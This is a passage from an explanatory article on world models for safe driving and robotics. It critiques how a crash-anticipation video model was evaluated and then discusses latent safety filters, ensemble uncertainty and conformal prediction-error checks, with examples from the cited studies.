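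The half-second test may overstate the new model's ability to anticipate crashes. The model receives the car's path as four points, at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. The team's timing details imply about six frames per second, which would put all four points after the collision. The path would then show how the car moved after the impact, and a model trained on crash videos could learn to associate an abrupt stop with a crash. Vista and GEM received the same path, but their training data contained hardly any crashes.

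Half a second before impact is also too late to prevent most accidents. A car travelling at 13 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared would still be moving at 9 metres per second when it hits.

The share of generated videos with a crash isn't a calibrated collision probability. After the team repeated some clips to balance the manoeuvres, 41 percent of the training samples showed crashes, far more than in real driving. If one situation in 10,000 were about to end in a crash, a model with a detection rate of 86 percent and a false collision rate of 1 percent would generate about 100 collisions for each real one. The team also generated only one video per scene. At 23 seconds per video, generating 500 to estimate a plan's risk would take more than three hours on one graphics processor.

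Comparing plans is easier than estimating probabilities, and it doesn't depend on paths recorded in a crash. The team used NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real driving. They selected 200 scenes in which two driving systems proposed different plans and only one plan succeeded by the benchmark's scoring. Choosing between the plans with the new model's videos gave an average driving score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 with Vista's videos and 0.959 for always choosing the better plan.

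The team also recorded six trials in which someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the path of a research van. They used each model to decide whether to brake or drive on at five moments before each crossing and five during it. During the crossings, the new model led to braking every time, compared with 30 percent of the time for Vista. Before the crossings, the new model led to unnecessary braking in 10 percent of cases and Vista in none. These results are much weaker evidence than 60 independent decisions would be, because a human drove the van throughout and moments from the same trial look alike.

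### Unfamiliar images and confident errors

These methods still depend on how the car interprets its current camera image. Like the planners that use covariances, a trajectory forecaster can't account for an object that the perception system has overlooked. A world model's encoder, like the robot car's VAE, may give an unfamiliar scene the latent state of a familiar one.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state. The filter then treats both alike, and neither a larger ensemble nor more samples can separate them. Engineers can add safety labels to the world model's training or train a separate encoder on those labels. Either approach makes the encoder more likely to keep details that matter for safety, but only for hazards that resemble the labelled ones.

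Seo and colleagues add a rule for unfamiliar images. If u exceeds ε even for the filter's safest action, the robot stops and asks for human help. In their Jenga examples, the robot continued when the target block had a new colour and stopped when the image differed greatly from the training data. A robot car would need the same behaviour in a repainted corridor. The examples don't show how often the rule fails. The ensemble can also react only to details that the encoder preserves.

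The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction when the image is familiar. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The images and steering commands were still familiar; only their consequences had changed. All the networks had learned the old consequences, so their disagreement stayed low across the whole area. Seo and colleagues' filter let the car hit an obstacle, as did two other latent filters.

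Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the distance between each predicted latent state and the one that the encoder infers from the new camera image. It calculates a radius from recent distances, using the same kind of adaptive conformal rule as Lin and colleagues. It then searches for the lowest value of V within that radius of the next predicted state. If V is 0.3 at the predicted state but −0.1 at another state within the radius, the filter intervenes. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

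This check detects a problem only after at least one wrong prediction, so the car must still have enough room to recover. It also compares two latent states from the same world model. If the encoder leaves a stepladder out of every state, the predictions will keep matching the encoded images until the car hits the ladder.
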